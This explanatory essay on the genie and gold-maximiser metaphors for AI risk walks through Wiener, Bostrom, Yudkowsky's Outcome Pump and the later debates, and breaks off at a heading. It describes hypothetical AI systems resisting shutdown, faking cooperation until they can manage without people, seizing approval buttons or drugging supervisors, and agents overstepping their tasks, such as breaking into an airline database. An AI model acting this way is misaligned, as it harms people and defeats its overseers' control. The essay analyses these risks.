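# The wish-granting genie and the gold maximiser: how a narrow goal given to a superintelligence could consume the world

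## From wish stories to goal-seeking machines: the background

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to a wish-granting genie. A genie grants a wish as worded and ignores whatever the wisher left unsaid, and the fear is that a powerful machine would treat its instructions the same way. In the gold version of the thought experiment, people build a superintelligence (a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and strategy) and tell it to get as much gold as possible. It strips the planet for gold and stops anyone from switching it off. Nobody has built such a machine, and people disagree about what would happen if somebody did and how much of the story already applies to today's weaker systems.

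### Four wish stories

Writers often run the old stories together, although different things go wrong in them.

King Midas asks the god Dionysus to make everything he touches turn to gold. In their September 2026 essay *AIs as Modern Genies*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan recount how his bread turns to gold, then his wine, then his daughter. Dionysus grants the wish exactly as Midas made it, but it was a bad thing to ask for.

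In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man with a magic talisman wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son, and that the company admits no liability but is giving him £200 as consolation. The wish itself is harmless, but the way it is granted is horrifying. The man wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away.

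In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is out. The wish and the first few buckets are harmless, but the boy does not know the words that stop the broom, and he is close to drowning when the master returns.

In the *Arabian Nights*, by contrast, a fisherman breaks the seal of Solomon on a vessel and frees a jinni that has already vowed to kill him, so a more carefully worded wish would not have helped.

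### Wiener's warning

Midas is now the usual emblem of the subject, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) applied the other three tales to machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He was arguing against a popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and change a machine's course. His counterexample was a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

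Wiener then turned to the machine's speed. People steer by feedback, which means they act, look at the result and correct. If a machine works faster than they can take in its results, they may not know until too late that they should turn it off, so even a working off switch may be useless. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand.

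He gave two examples from outside the fairy tales. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In the second example, a learning machine trains for nuclear war by playing a war game whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants. The machine may then find a policy that wins on points but destroys the nation.

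Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He feared a wrong purpose that nobody could correct in time. A badly chosen purpose is only a nuisance in a slow machine that anyone can interrupt, because somebody can fix it. He also doubted that greater intelligence would make machines easier to govern. People want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but he thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible.

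In the article, Wiener loosely describes the magic in all three tales as "literal-minded", which fits the broom well but doesn't fit the murderous jinni at all.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The word "genie" took on a narrower sense in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom sorted possible superintelligent systems by how they would work with people. *Superintelligence 15*, notes for a reading group on the book, summarises his definitions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue objectives that may lie far in the future. Because each could more or less do the work of the others, choosing among them is a question of how to control the system.

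A genie under this definition need not be literal-minded. Bostrom thought it would be nice to have one that looked for the intentions behind the wisher's exact words. A genie might also describe its plan before carrying it out. According to the reading-group notes, such previews are difficult because a system that is wrong about what people value, and does not know where it is wrong, cannot know which details of its plan to point out.

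The difference between a genie and a sovereign can be as small as the wording of a command. A genie told to "fetch me a kilogram of gold" finishes the job and waits for its next order. If it is told to "get as much gold as possible", it never finishes, so it effectively becomes a sovereign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that even oracles, which seem safer because they only answer questions, need goals to decide what to find out and how to think.

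### The terms, by way of a shopping list

Suppose a family uses software to do its weekly shopping, with the instruction to feed four people for as little money as possible. The software is an optimiser, meaning that it searches possible actions, here baskets of food, for those that score highest on some objective. The objective is the quantity or condition it uses to rank outcomes, in this case the total bill, where lower is better. The bill is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the family wants, which is to eat decently without wasting money. The proxy works as long as the software is only picking the cheaper of two brands of pasta. If the software makes the bill as low as possible, the family gets a sack of rice and a block of lard.

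The software might also sign the family up for a loyalty card. Getting the card is an instrumental goal, one the software pursues because it helps to reach another goal. A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence with the same instruction would have far more ways to lower the total than comparing prices, and some would be illegal.

Three kinds of genie would buy the lard, each for a different reason. A malicious shopper would buy it to make the family miserable. A literal-minded one would buy it because it thought the instruction was everything the family meant. An indifferent one could accurately describe what the family likes to eat, but would buy the lard anyway because it ranks baskets by total price alone. "Indifferent" here means only that the objective has no term for the family's enjoyment.

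The argument about AI needs only the indifferent genie. Malice would require human-like motives, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) warns against assuming that an artificial mind would have any. Bostrom wrote that one can conceive of an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He thought such a system would be easier to build than one with human-like values, a claim that looks less obvious now that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The genie need not be literal-minded either. A machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant, a point often used to dismiss the genie story, but it could still do harm if that understanding had no effect on how it ranked its options.

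### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. This is his answer to another natural reaction, that anything so intelligent would see how pointless it is to pile up gold.

His argument depends heavily on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather plan for agony on a future Tuesday than for the mildest pain on any other day. Many people would call him irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and an observer would need to know about his planning to predict what he will do.

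Bostrom attached caveats to the thesis. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about logical possibility. It removes one reason for comfort, but it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked, or that a superintelligence would probably have a bad one.

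In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected to the argument that a superintelligence with a narrow goal would be dangerous. The mathematician Olle Häggström sets out their objection and answers it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Müller and Cannon hold that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine must exceed humans at practically everything, but for its intelligence to be compatible with any goal, it needs only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal it has. They argue that a machine that exceeds humans at practically everything would also exceed them at ethics, so it would reflect on its goal, see that killing everyone for gold is monstrous, and drop it.

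Müller and Cannon list four replies their opponents might make: the machine cannot reflect on its goals, it can but never does, it reflects on them but does not revise them, or it revises them but does not act on the revision. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can, by definition, do any thinking that humans can. He rejects the fourth because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a machine would reflect on its final goal.

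Häggström argues that a machine considering a new goal would judge it by its current goal, the only standard it has while deliberating. His example is a machine that makes paperclips. A gold-maximising machine would likewise compare how much gold it would end up with if it kept its goal or switched to, say, protecting ecosystems. Keeping the goal would nearly always yield more gold. Häggström allows for exceptions under threat. If a stronger machine promised 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips for switching and the destruction of every paperclip for refusing, the paperclip machine would switch because that would best serve its old goal.

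The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a machine could not rise above its narrow view and recognise a worthier goal. Häggström replied that a machine which did so never had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal was to make paperclips until something worthier came along. He concedes that this is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The assumption fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and whoever learns them will necessarily act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical that all three are true, and argues that the chance that they are lowers the risk without removing it. Even if they are true, people might not be safe. Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality requires getting as much pleasure as possible from each kilogram of matter, and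 human brains are a poor use of matter by that measure.

Häggström's reply seems right about the machine he describes, which already has one fixed final goal and ranks everything by it. Real systems may not be like that. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden and colleagues (2023) observe that humans are the most generally intelligent species known and do not obviously act to maximise anything. They leave open whether a superintelligence would.

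### The comparison in 2026

For decades, writers used the genie as a metaphor for machines that nobody could build. In 2026 they began to use it for AI agents, which are products on sale. These agents are language models that use tools such as a browser or a payment account to carry out a task over many steps, often without checking back with the user.

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, begin with a request for coffee. A friend will pour a cup or buy one, not bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, even though the request didn't rule those out. An AI agent might buy a coffee plantation. Schneier and Raghavan argue that longer instructions will not close this gap between what people say and what they mean. They cite an exchange from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which someone asks whether there is any water in the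 refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant.

They distinguish two kinds of harmful genie. A "Dionysus" genie misreads the wish, for instance by changing the user's phone number to stop spam calls. A "golem" genie, which they name after the clay guardian of Prague, grants the wish as intended but does damage along the way, such as breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. A single task can go wrong in both ways. Under this scheme, Midas's wish was granted by a Dionysus, and the gold maximiser is a golem.

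They propose measuring the gap between what a user asked for, as a reasonable person would understand it, and what the agent did. Plain failures, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, would not count. Testers would put an agent in a walled-off copy of a real system and give it tasks that tempt it to cut corners, including some that nobody could complete honestly. They would weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also run the same model with more and less freedom to act, because the behaviour depends on both the model and the software around it. And they would have to give credit for useful work, or an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. A newsletter reply, EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), objects that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared, and finds the framing incomplete.

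Raghavan and Schneier open their September essay with three incidents involving AI agents from earlier in the year, and draw a political lesson from the same wish stories. Midas could not have listed in advance every restriction his wish needed, and neither can anyone who gives an agent a task. The wishers they have in mind are mostly powerful people, from kings and generals to chief executives, who make wishes on behalf of others. Raghavan and Schneier note that laws, unions and courts shaped earlier technologies, usually after preventable damage, and conclude that nobody needs technical training to have a say in AI. They also claim that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request. Better models may well make this complaint about literal-minded genies out of date, but an agent that grasped the context perfectly could still disregard it.

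Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, uses both Midas and the maximiser. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an excerpt from his book *God AI*, Walsh (2026) describes the problem as a poorly thought-out prompt that leads an advanced AI to disastrous results. In an article for *The Guardian*, which the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice summarised in *Strokovnjak za umetno inteligenco*, he writes that the paperclip machine would be dangerous because it is indifferent to people. It does not hate them, but their atoms would be more useful to it as paperclips. Walsh thinks superintelligence is probably still a good way off, because today's models do very well at specific tasks but don't surpass people in every field. Schneier and Raghavan agree that no AI can yet turn the world's production over to paperclips, but they worry about an agent charging a million paperclips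 to somebody's credit card.

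## A rescue from a burning building: what a wish leaves out

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky showed how much a wish leaves out by imagining a genie with no mind, so that nobody could blame its bad results on malice or stupidity. The genie is the Outcome Pump, a pocket device with a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Its user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building. The user's elderly mother is inside, and nobody is close enough to hear a shout for help.

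### How the Outcome Pump works

If the Pump resets time whenever a coin lands tails, its user only ever sees heads. The Pump can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. In Yudkowsky's example, it resets 99% of the futures where the coin lands heads and 1% of those where the coin lands tails. A fair coin then comes up tails 99 times out of 100.

In general, the Pump multiplies the ordinary probability of each future by the chance that the future escapes a reset. Suppose a future x has the ordinary probability p(x), and the Pump resets it with probability r(x). The chance that time runs into x and stays there is p(x) × (1 − r(x)). After a reset, time starts again with the same odds, so the repetition favours no future over another. The results only need rescaling so that they add up to 1:

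P(x) = p(x)(1 − r(x)) ÷ Σ p(y)(1 − r(y))

The sum runs over all possible futures y. For the coin, heads gets 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and tails gets 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, a ratio of 1 to 99.

A user who wants as much as possible of something can make the Pump's reset probability fall as the amount rises. Yudkowsky's example is a mysterious machine that spits out money. The Pump resets with a probability of 99.999999% if the machine pays $10 and 99.99999% if it pays $100. A $10 payout is therefore kept once in a hundred million times and a $100 payout once in ten million, so the Pump favours $100 by ten to one. The user doesn't need to know the largest sum the machine could pay.

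The Pump cannot break the laws of physics, and if a wish is too unlikely, the Pump breaks down before granting it. A broken Pump cannot reset anything, so when a breakdown is more likely than the wish, the user will probably get a breakdown.

The Pump takes no instructions in English, so the user holds up a photo of the mother, lets the Pump's scanners match it to her body, and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The table works through this wish with invented numbers and only three possible futures.

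| Future | Ordinary probability | Her distance from the centre | Chance that the future escapes a reset | Product | Probability with the Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 98.9% | 0 m | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.9% |
| A rescuer carries her out | 1% | 20 m | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 9.0% |
| The gas main explodes and throws her out | 0.1% | 100 m | 1 in 10 | 0.0001 | 90.1% |

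Without the Pump, a rescue is ten times as likely as an explosion, but the Pump reverses those odds. In Yudkowsky's story, the gas main explodes and throws the mother's body away from the building's former centre.

The wish used distance as a proxy for rescue, which would have worked well in ordinary life. In the table, she is rescued in ten of every eleven ordinary futures in which she leaves the building. The proxy fails because the Pump selects a future for distance alone and makes it common even if it would ordinarily be rare.

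Yudkowsky thinks the wish sounds safe because people never consider the plans they would find appalling. He compares this to a mistake made by some early biologists, who held that if natural selection favoured small groups, animals would evolve to hold back from breeding. When experimenters selected laboratory populations for small size, they got cannibalism instead, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of the solution they would have chosen themselves.

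### Repairing the wish

An obvious repair, which Yudkowsky doesn't try in the story, is to reset every future in which the mother is dead. Suppose staying inside kills her, and one explosion in a hundred leaves her alive but terribly injured. The product for the rescue is still 0.00001, and the product for an explosion she survives is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001. A rescue is now ten times as likely as an explosion, so the repair helps a good deal.

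Adding the word "alive" is no longer enough if the user makes distance count for more. Suppose that a future in which she ends up 20 metres away escapes a reset only once in a million times, while one in which she ends up 100 metres away still escapes once in ten. The rescue's product drops to 0.00000001, and an explosion that maims her becomes a hundred times as likely as a rescue. The word "alive" rules out the worst result, but it doesn't rule out burns or broken bones.

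Yudkowsky's first fix is to forbid the explosion. The user tells the Pump to reset any future in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume. With that rule in place, the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, which is meant to remove any result that the user would hate. It resets almost every future in which the user presses the button, so the futures that remain are mostly those in which the user is content or cannot press it. In the story, a flaming beam falls on the user before they can reach the button.

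One reader of the essay proposed a better design, in which the Pump has two loose wires and resets time unless they touch. The user touches them together once the mother is safe. This takes account of everything the user cares about without anyone having to write it down. A falling beam could still push the wires together, or the user could wrongly believe she was safe. But if a proper rescue is much more likely than those accidents, the user will usually get one. Yudkowsky's verdict that "no wish is safe" seems too strong for a modest wish and a device this simple.

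Yudkowsky argues that each repair to the wish records only one judgement, and there are a great many. The user would rather have the mother unhurt than burned. A firefighter leading her out is better than a giant purple monster seizing her, but the monster is better than the fire. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die while running for help, though better if it lived. Yudkowsky asks whether the rescue would be worth the life of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether it matters if the mother has a terminal illness and eighteen months to live. He compares writing such clauses to teaching a computer arithmetic by typing in one sum after another, without telling it how to add.

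### How much a safe wish would have to contain

Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds. The first kind shares the wisher's judgement so completely that the wisher can safely ask it to do whatever he or she ought to wish for. No wish is safe with the second kind, which includes the Outcome Pump. The third kind is not very powerful or intelligent. Readers have objected that genies should fall on a continuum, and the arithmetic above supports them because the danger depends on how likely a decent outcome was to begin with and how strongly the device favours extreme outcomes.

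This sorting rests on the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. The program would have to reproduce all the judgements a person would make about which outcomes are better. It would be finite, because a brain is finite, but Yudkowsky argues that it would not be small. He also argues that people's values can't be reduced to happiness or to having descendants. He concludes that no safe wish is shorter than "an entire human morality".

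In a comment of February 2024, Yudkowsky guessed that the right values would take perhaps a few tens of thousands of bits to list, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He thought that any length between a hundred bits and a billion would pose roughly the same problem. Just 100 bits have about 10<sup>30</sup> possible settings, so a machine would be very unlikely to get even quite simple values by luck, and some process would have to aim at them. Another reader pointed out that this also weakens the argument from complexity. If a machine would miss simple values by chance as surely as complex ones, the difficulty lies in how people give a machine its values, and the length of the list matters much less.

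Complexity would matter even less if a slightly wrong list led to only a slightly worse world. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that small errors could do much more damage. If the list left out people's dislike of boredom, for instance, they might spend eternity replaying a single highly optimised experience. Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, has replied that his examples are rather special kinds of small error, since each removes something important entirely. The essay on wishes doesn't settle this, because the explosion it describes is not a small departure from a rescue.

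In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called it "perverse instantiation" when a superintelligence meets the terms of its goal in a way that goes against what the people who set the goal intended. In an example published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, a superintelligence whose goal is to maximise human happiness might find it easier to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world that suits them as they are.

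### Would a superintelligence know what people meant?

People who think the whole argument is confused often attack the example of the jars. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore asks how a machine could be clever enough to overpower everyone and still believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into jars. He notes that if a person proposed this, most others would take it as a sign of insanity.

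Loosemore's more careful argument does not depend on the machine sharing human morals. A superintelligence would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are imprecise, new evidence can overturn its beliefs, and it often has to stop a search before finishing. If its programmers tell it that the plan with the jars results from a design error, that is strong evidence of a mistake. To go ahead anyway, the machine would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thinks a machine that held it while knowing itself to be fallible would contain a contradiction. Such a machine would presumably also have ignored inconvenient evidence throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

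Loosemore also thinks the failure is easy to prevent. Programmers could add code that makes the machine check with them before it acts on a doubtful plan. Yudkowsky had considered such code and called it an extremely good idea, but he worried that a machine meant to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asks why the machine would not have to check with them before rewiring their brains. He thinks Yudkowsky has assumed, without saying so, that efficiency outranks every other rule, when a designer could rank it lower.

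Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. His answer became a slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care." Like the indifferent shopper that bought the lard, the genie could understand its programmers perfectly and still rank outcomes by a formula that left out their wishes.

The programmers also can't leave the formula for the machine to correct once it is clever enough. Bensinger pointed out that they write it at the beginning, when they don't fully understand human values. They could include an instruction to adopt better values later, but they would still have to specify what counts as better, and the machine would follow whatever they specified.

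A reader of Loosemore's paper put the same reply in terms of code. Programmers write a rule, B001, meant to represent benevolence, and build a machine that maximises it. The machine works out that they really wanted a different rule, B002. The reader asked why the machine would change itself to maximise B002. Loosemore answered that the question only repeated the position his paper had refuted.

The reader's argument seems stronger. Loosemore's contradiction arises only if the plan rests on a false belief, and the machine in the example has no false beliefs, including about what its programmers meant. A machine that knows its reasoning is fallible has good reason to recheck its facts. But B001 is a way of ranking outcomes, and new facts about the programmers do not change how it ranks them unless it already refers to what the programmers want.

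Loosemore's argument about design is stronger. Nobody has to build a machine that pursues one formula regardless of what people tell it. Assistance games, which relate to the off-switch question, are one attempt to build a machine that treats people's wishes as something it still has to learn. The hard part of Loosemore's own proposal is defining what counts as asking. A question worded to get a yes might count, and so might asking people whom the machine has already deceived.

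He was also right to doubt that every future AI would be a logic engine with a list of goals. He favoured systems that satisfy many weak constraints at once, as he thought human brains do, and expected them to be far more sensitive to context. Today's language models are neural networks, which are closer to his picture than to the logic engine.

### Language models and the broom

Language models reopened the dispute because they are good at understanding what people want, which genies in stories are bad at. The word "understanding" can cover three abilities: grasping what somebody wants, stating it in a form that others can inspect and use, and being motivated by it. An experienced nurse may see at once that a patient is in pain but be unable to write down a rule for spotting it. A swindler may grasp what his victim wants, and describe it well, without being motivated by it.

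In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) accepted that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. But he argued that they had expected two separate difficulties: writing down a function that measures how good any outcome is, and getting a machine to care about that function. He thought OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had made the first look much easier, because anyone could describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome was good, and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. GPT-4 also usually did what its users meant, even when that differed from the literal meaning of their words.

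Barnett supported the historical part of his case with MIRI's own statements. In a 2017 talk, MIRI researcher Nate Soares used the sorcerer's apprentice story from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which a broom fills a cauldron, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Soares attributed the trouble first to everything Mickey Mouse had left out of the broom's objective. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically on a task like filling a cauldron. He suspected that MIRI had found the problem so daunting because it expected machines to master language only just before they became dangerous, too late for anyone to use the skill. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee such good language skills so early.

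Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which he quotes, explains why a system could understand those values without caring about them. People can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without deciding that contraceptives are abhorrent.

In a February 2024 comment, Yudkowsky drew the same distinction between what a system believes and what it prefers. He wrote that the essay on wishes was about how much information has to get into the preferences. He had not claimed in the essay that getting it there would be hard, and his argument left open the possibility that people might simply type in 13,333 answers. In 2007 he would have said that a superintelligence could obviously predict how people feel about burning grandmothers, so a language model's ability to answer questions about them told him nothing new about how hard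 it would be to make a superintelligence care.

A reader called cubefox replied that this understated what the models did. Even early models trained to follow instructions, cubefox said, mostly did what people asked, which is more than predicting what people would like. Barnett agreed, and asked Yudkowsky at what level of ability the trouble should begin. As a test case, he suggested a model roughly as capable at long computer tasks as a person in the top one per cent. He asked whether it would count against the theory if such a model followed instructions as people meant them and let people switch it off.

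In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to struggle to understand or predict human values. He pointed out that the example does not contain an AI.

That last defence persuaded few of the people who answered it. One reader pointed out that the essay includes highly intelligent genies as well as the mindless Pump, and that Yudkowsky had written in 2007 of people who "wish to the genie of an imagined AI". The reader thought the essay was a parable about AI that many people had misread. Barnett replied that he had never attributed the mistaken view to Yudkowsky, and that he objected not to the parable itself but to its use as evidence that stating human values is hard. If people had a reliable function for rating outcomes, he argued, they would only need to make a machine care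 about that function, which is much simpler than making it care about everything the function describes.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody can attach a function to a machine directly, because the function has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If the function is a person pressing a button, a powerful machine may find that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, partly because judging work tends to be easier than producing it.

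The arithmetic of the Outcome Pump is some reason to side with Yudkowsky here, at least for very powerful optimisers. A language model that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person will sometimes be wrong, but the errors hardly matter if it is choosing among a few sensible plans. A powerful search for the highest-rated outcome would favour any outcome that the model wrongly rated very highly, just as the Pump favoured the explosion. People can already use clever prompts to get bad answers from language models, and a commenter on the essay argued for that reason against using current models as the final judge of outcomes.

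But the order of events counts in Barnett's favour. Another reader described an old paradox in which a machine must understand human values before it can care about them, but any machine able to understand them is already capable enough to be lethal. Language models acquired much of that understanding while people could still switch them off and retrain them, so developers can now train for behaviour that respects those values. Such training doesn't settle what produces the good behaviour. The reader suggested genuine caring, deception or a sort of detachment as possibilities, which could all look the same in ordinary use.

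Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that critics have no standard argument to answer, only a community with Yudkowsky as its central figure. Like Barnett's question about the capable model, the title calls for people who predict disaster to say what would prove them wrong.

### Commands in English

Some readers dislike the genie comparison for the more basic reason that programs, unlike genies, do not take commands in English. On this view, the famous machine that turns the world into paperclips optimises a programmer's careless formal definition of making paperclips, and never has to interpret a sentence. This objection does not apply to the Outcome Pump. Its user shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" only for luck, and specifies the wish with a photo and a distance.

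A related complaint is that a real programmer would probably define paperclips inside a simulation, with simulated wire and a simulated workshop, and look for designs that worked well there. That objective wouldn't cover the real world unless someone did extra work to extend it.

Language models have weakened the complaint about English, because users type wishes in ordinary sentences and the models usually fill in what the users left out. Someone who asks for help getting a relative out of a fire, without ruling out explosives, can still expect advice to call the fire brigade.

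The model learns to do this in training, though, which uses more than English commands. Developers adjust a model so that it scores better on numerical measures, such as how well it predicts text or how highly people rate its answers. These measures are proxies, and they can leave things out just as the distance from a building did. A model can also learn to pursue something other than what its training rewarded, a different failure that simple video games show more clearly. So a user can now make a loosely worded request with fair confidence, but developers still face much the same problem as the person holding the Pump.

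## The gold maximiser: from a mine to a planet

The gold maximiser is a superintelligence told to get as much gold as possible. Unlike the Outcome Pump, which only picks among futures that might have happened anyway, it makes plans and carries them out. The story has no obvious author and is a variant of two older thought experiments, one about a mathematical computer and one about paperclips.

### Two older machines

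Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, imagined a program for settling the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. He suggested that it might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the reasoning for a similar machine trying to prove a theorem. A little more time, computing power or physical security makes success a little more likely, so the machine may turn the whole planet into computing resources.

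The paperclip maximiser dates from 2003, when Yudkowsky mentioned the idea on a mailing list and Bostrom described it in a paper on the ethics of advanced AI. The writer Mark O'Connell retells it in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026). In his version, a superintelligence working for a stationery company is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all available matter, living things included, into paperclips or the means of making them. O'Connell never believed the story, but it interested him as an example of how rationalism, taken to extremes, can become a kind of madness. This criticises the people who tell the story without identifying a faulty step in its reasoning.

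The goal is deliberately absurd. According to *paperclip maximizer* (2022), an online wiki entry, paperclips suit the purpose because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, as they do about curing cancer or winning wars. Gold is less neutral, but people know roughly how much of it there is and where it lies, so a reader can follow the agent from one source to the next.

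### From the first ingot to the core

Suppose a mining company builds the agent and gives it a budget. The agent compares each action with the best other use of the same money, machines, energy and time. The cost of an action is therefore the gold that the agent gives up by not doing something else. If G is the total amount of gold the agent expects to end up with, it carries on with an activity as long as

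gain in G from the activity > gain in G from the best alternative

A human mining company stops digging when the next ounce costs more than it would sell for. The agent has no such stopping point, because it values money only for the gold that money can get. When a rich deposit runs out, a poor one that was not worth mining before becomes the best option left.

| Source | Gold it holds, in tonnes | What keeps the agent from stopping there |
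|---|---|---|
| Gold people have already mined | About 200,000 | Prices rise as it buys, until a mine yields more gold for the same money |
| Known deposits worth mining today | About 60,000 | The ore gets poorer, until ordinary rock is the best source left |
| The continental crust | About 26 billion | Other sources hold far more |
| The Earth's core | Perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> | Other planets and stars hold more still |

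In the wiki entry's example, a paperclip maximiser of roughly human intelligence would collect paperclips and earn money to buy more. A gold maximiser would do the same with coins, jewellery and bullion, and at this stage it would look like an unusually keen investor. All the gold ever mined would fit in a cube about 22 metres on each side. Some owners, such as central banks and married couples, would refuse to sell at almost any price.

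It also opens mines. Ore worth digging today typically holds a gram or more of gold per tonne. Ordinary continental rock holds about 1.3 parts per billion, or one gram in every 770 tonnes, but there is a great deal of ordinary rock. The continental crust has a mass of about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> kg, which gives

1.3 × 10<sup>−9</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> kg = 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> kg = 2.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> tonnes

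That is 130,000 times as much gold as people have ever mined. Both inputs are rounded estimates, so the result is only approximate.

Extracting this gold would ruin a company, because the electricity would cost more than the gold would sell for. If grinding a tonne of rock takes 20 kilowatt-hours, a typical figure for present-day mills, then one tonne of gold takes about 15 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a small European country uses in a year. The agent would ignore the financial loss and extract the gold anyway, unless the same electricity could produce more gold elsewhere, which may not be possible once the good deposits are gone.

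Grinding up the whole crust would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> joules, more than two million years of humanity's present energy use. The Sun gives off that much in about four seconds. An agent trying to finish the job would therefore look for energy in space long before it had processed the continents.

Most of the Earth's gold lies deeper still, in the core, because gold dissolves readily in molten iron and sank with it when the planet formed. Geochemists can only estimate how much the core holds, but at half a gram per tonne it would be about 10<sup>15</sup> tonnes, tens of thousands of times as much as the crust. The core lies under 2,900 kilometres of rock, and taking the whole planet apart against its own gravity would need at least 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, about a week of the Sun's entire output. Metal-rich asteroids have similar concentrations of gold without thousands of kilometres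 of rock on top, so the agent would probably go to them first.

Besides mining gold in other solar systems, the agent could make it. In an online exchange about a machine that manufactures gold ingots, one participant pointed out that the machine could use nuclear reactions to turn lead or bismuth into gold. Physicists have already done this, in minute quantities and at enormous expense. If manufactured gold counts, the agent would run short of energy before ore, so it would have a use for the energy of every star it could reach.

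### What the formula leaves out

The agent ranks outcomes only by G, and the formula has no term for harvests, breathable air or who owns the gold. Suppose one plan yields 1,000,000 tonnes of gold and leaves the world's farmland alone, and another yields 1,000,001 tonnes and ruins the farmland. The agent picks the second plan, and would do so even if the difference were a single gram.

In Raghavan and Schneier's small-scale example of the same omission, an agent told to reduce a company's costs cancels an essential emergency service. In that case, somebody would notice and restore it.

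Farmland and air would still matter to the gold maximiser as long as they affected how much gold it got. While it depends on human miners, banks and power stations, it has good reason to keep people fed, pay its bills and obey the law. Bostrom warns against relying on such reasons. In his example, a machine that calculates the digits of pi cooperates with people while this produces more digits, but changes its behaviour as soon as it expects to get more digits by destroying people. Years of honest dealing by a gold maximiser would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do once it could manage without people.

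People themselves would be very poor ore. A human body contains something like 0.2 milligrams of gold, so everyone alive has less than two tonnes between them. The danger to people comes from the agent's use for the land and energy they live on, and from what they might do to stop it. (Why it would resist being switched off needs a separate argument.)

### Gathering everything except gold

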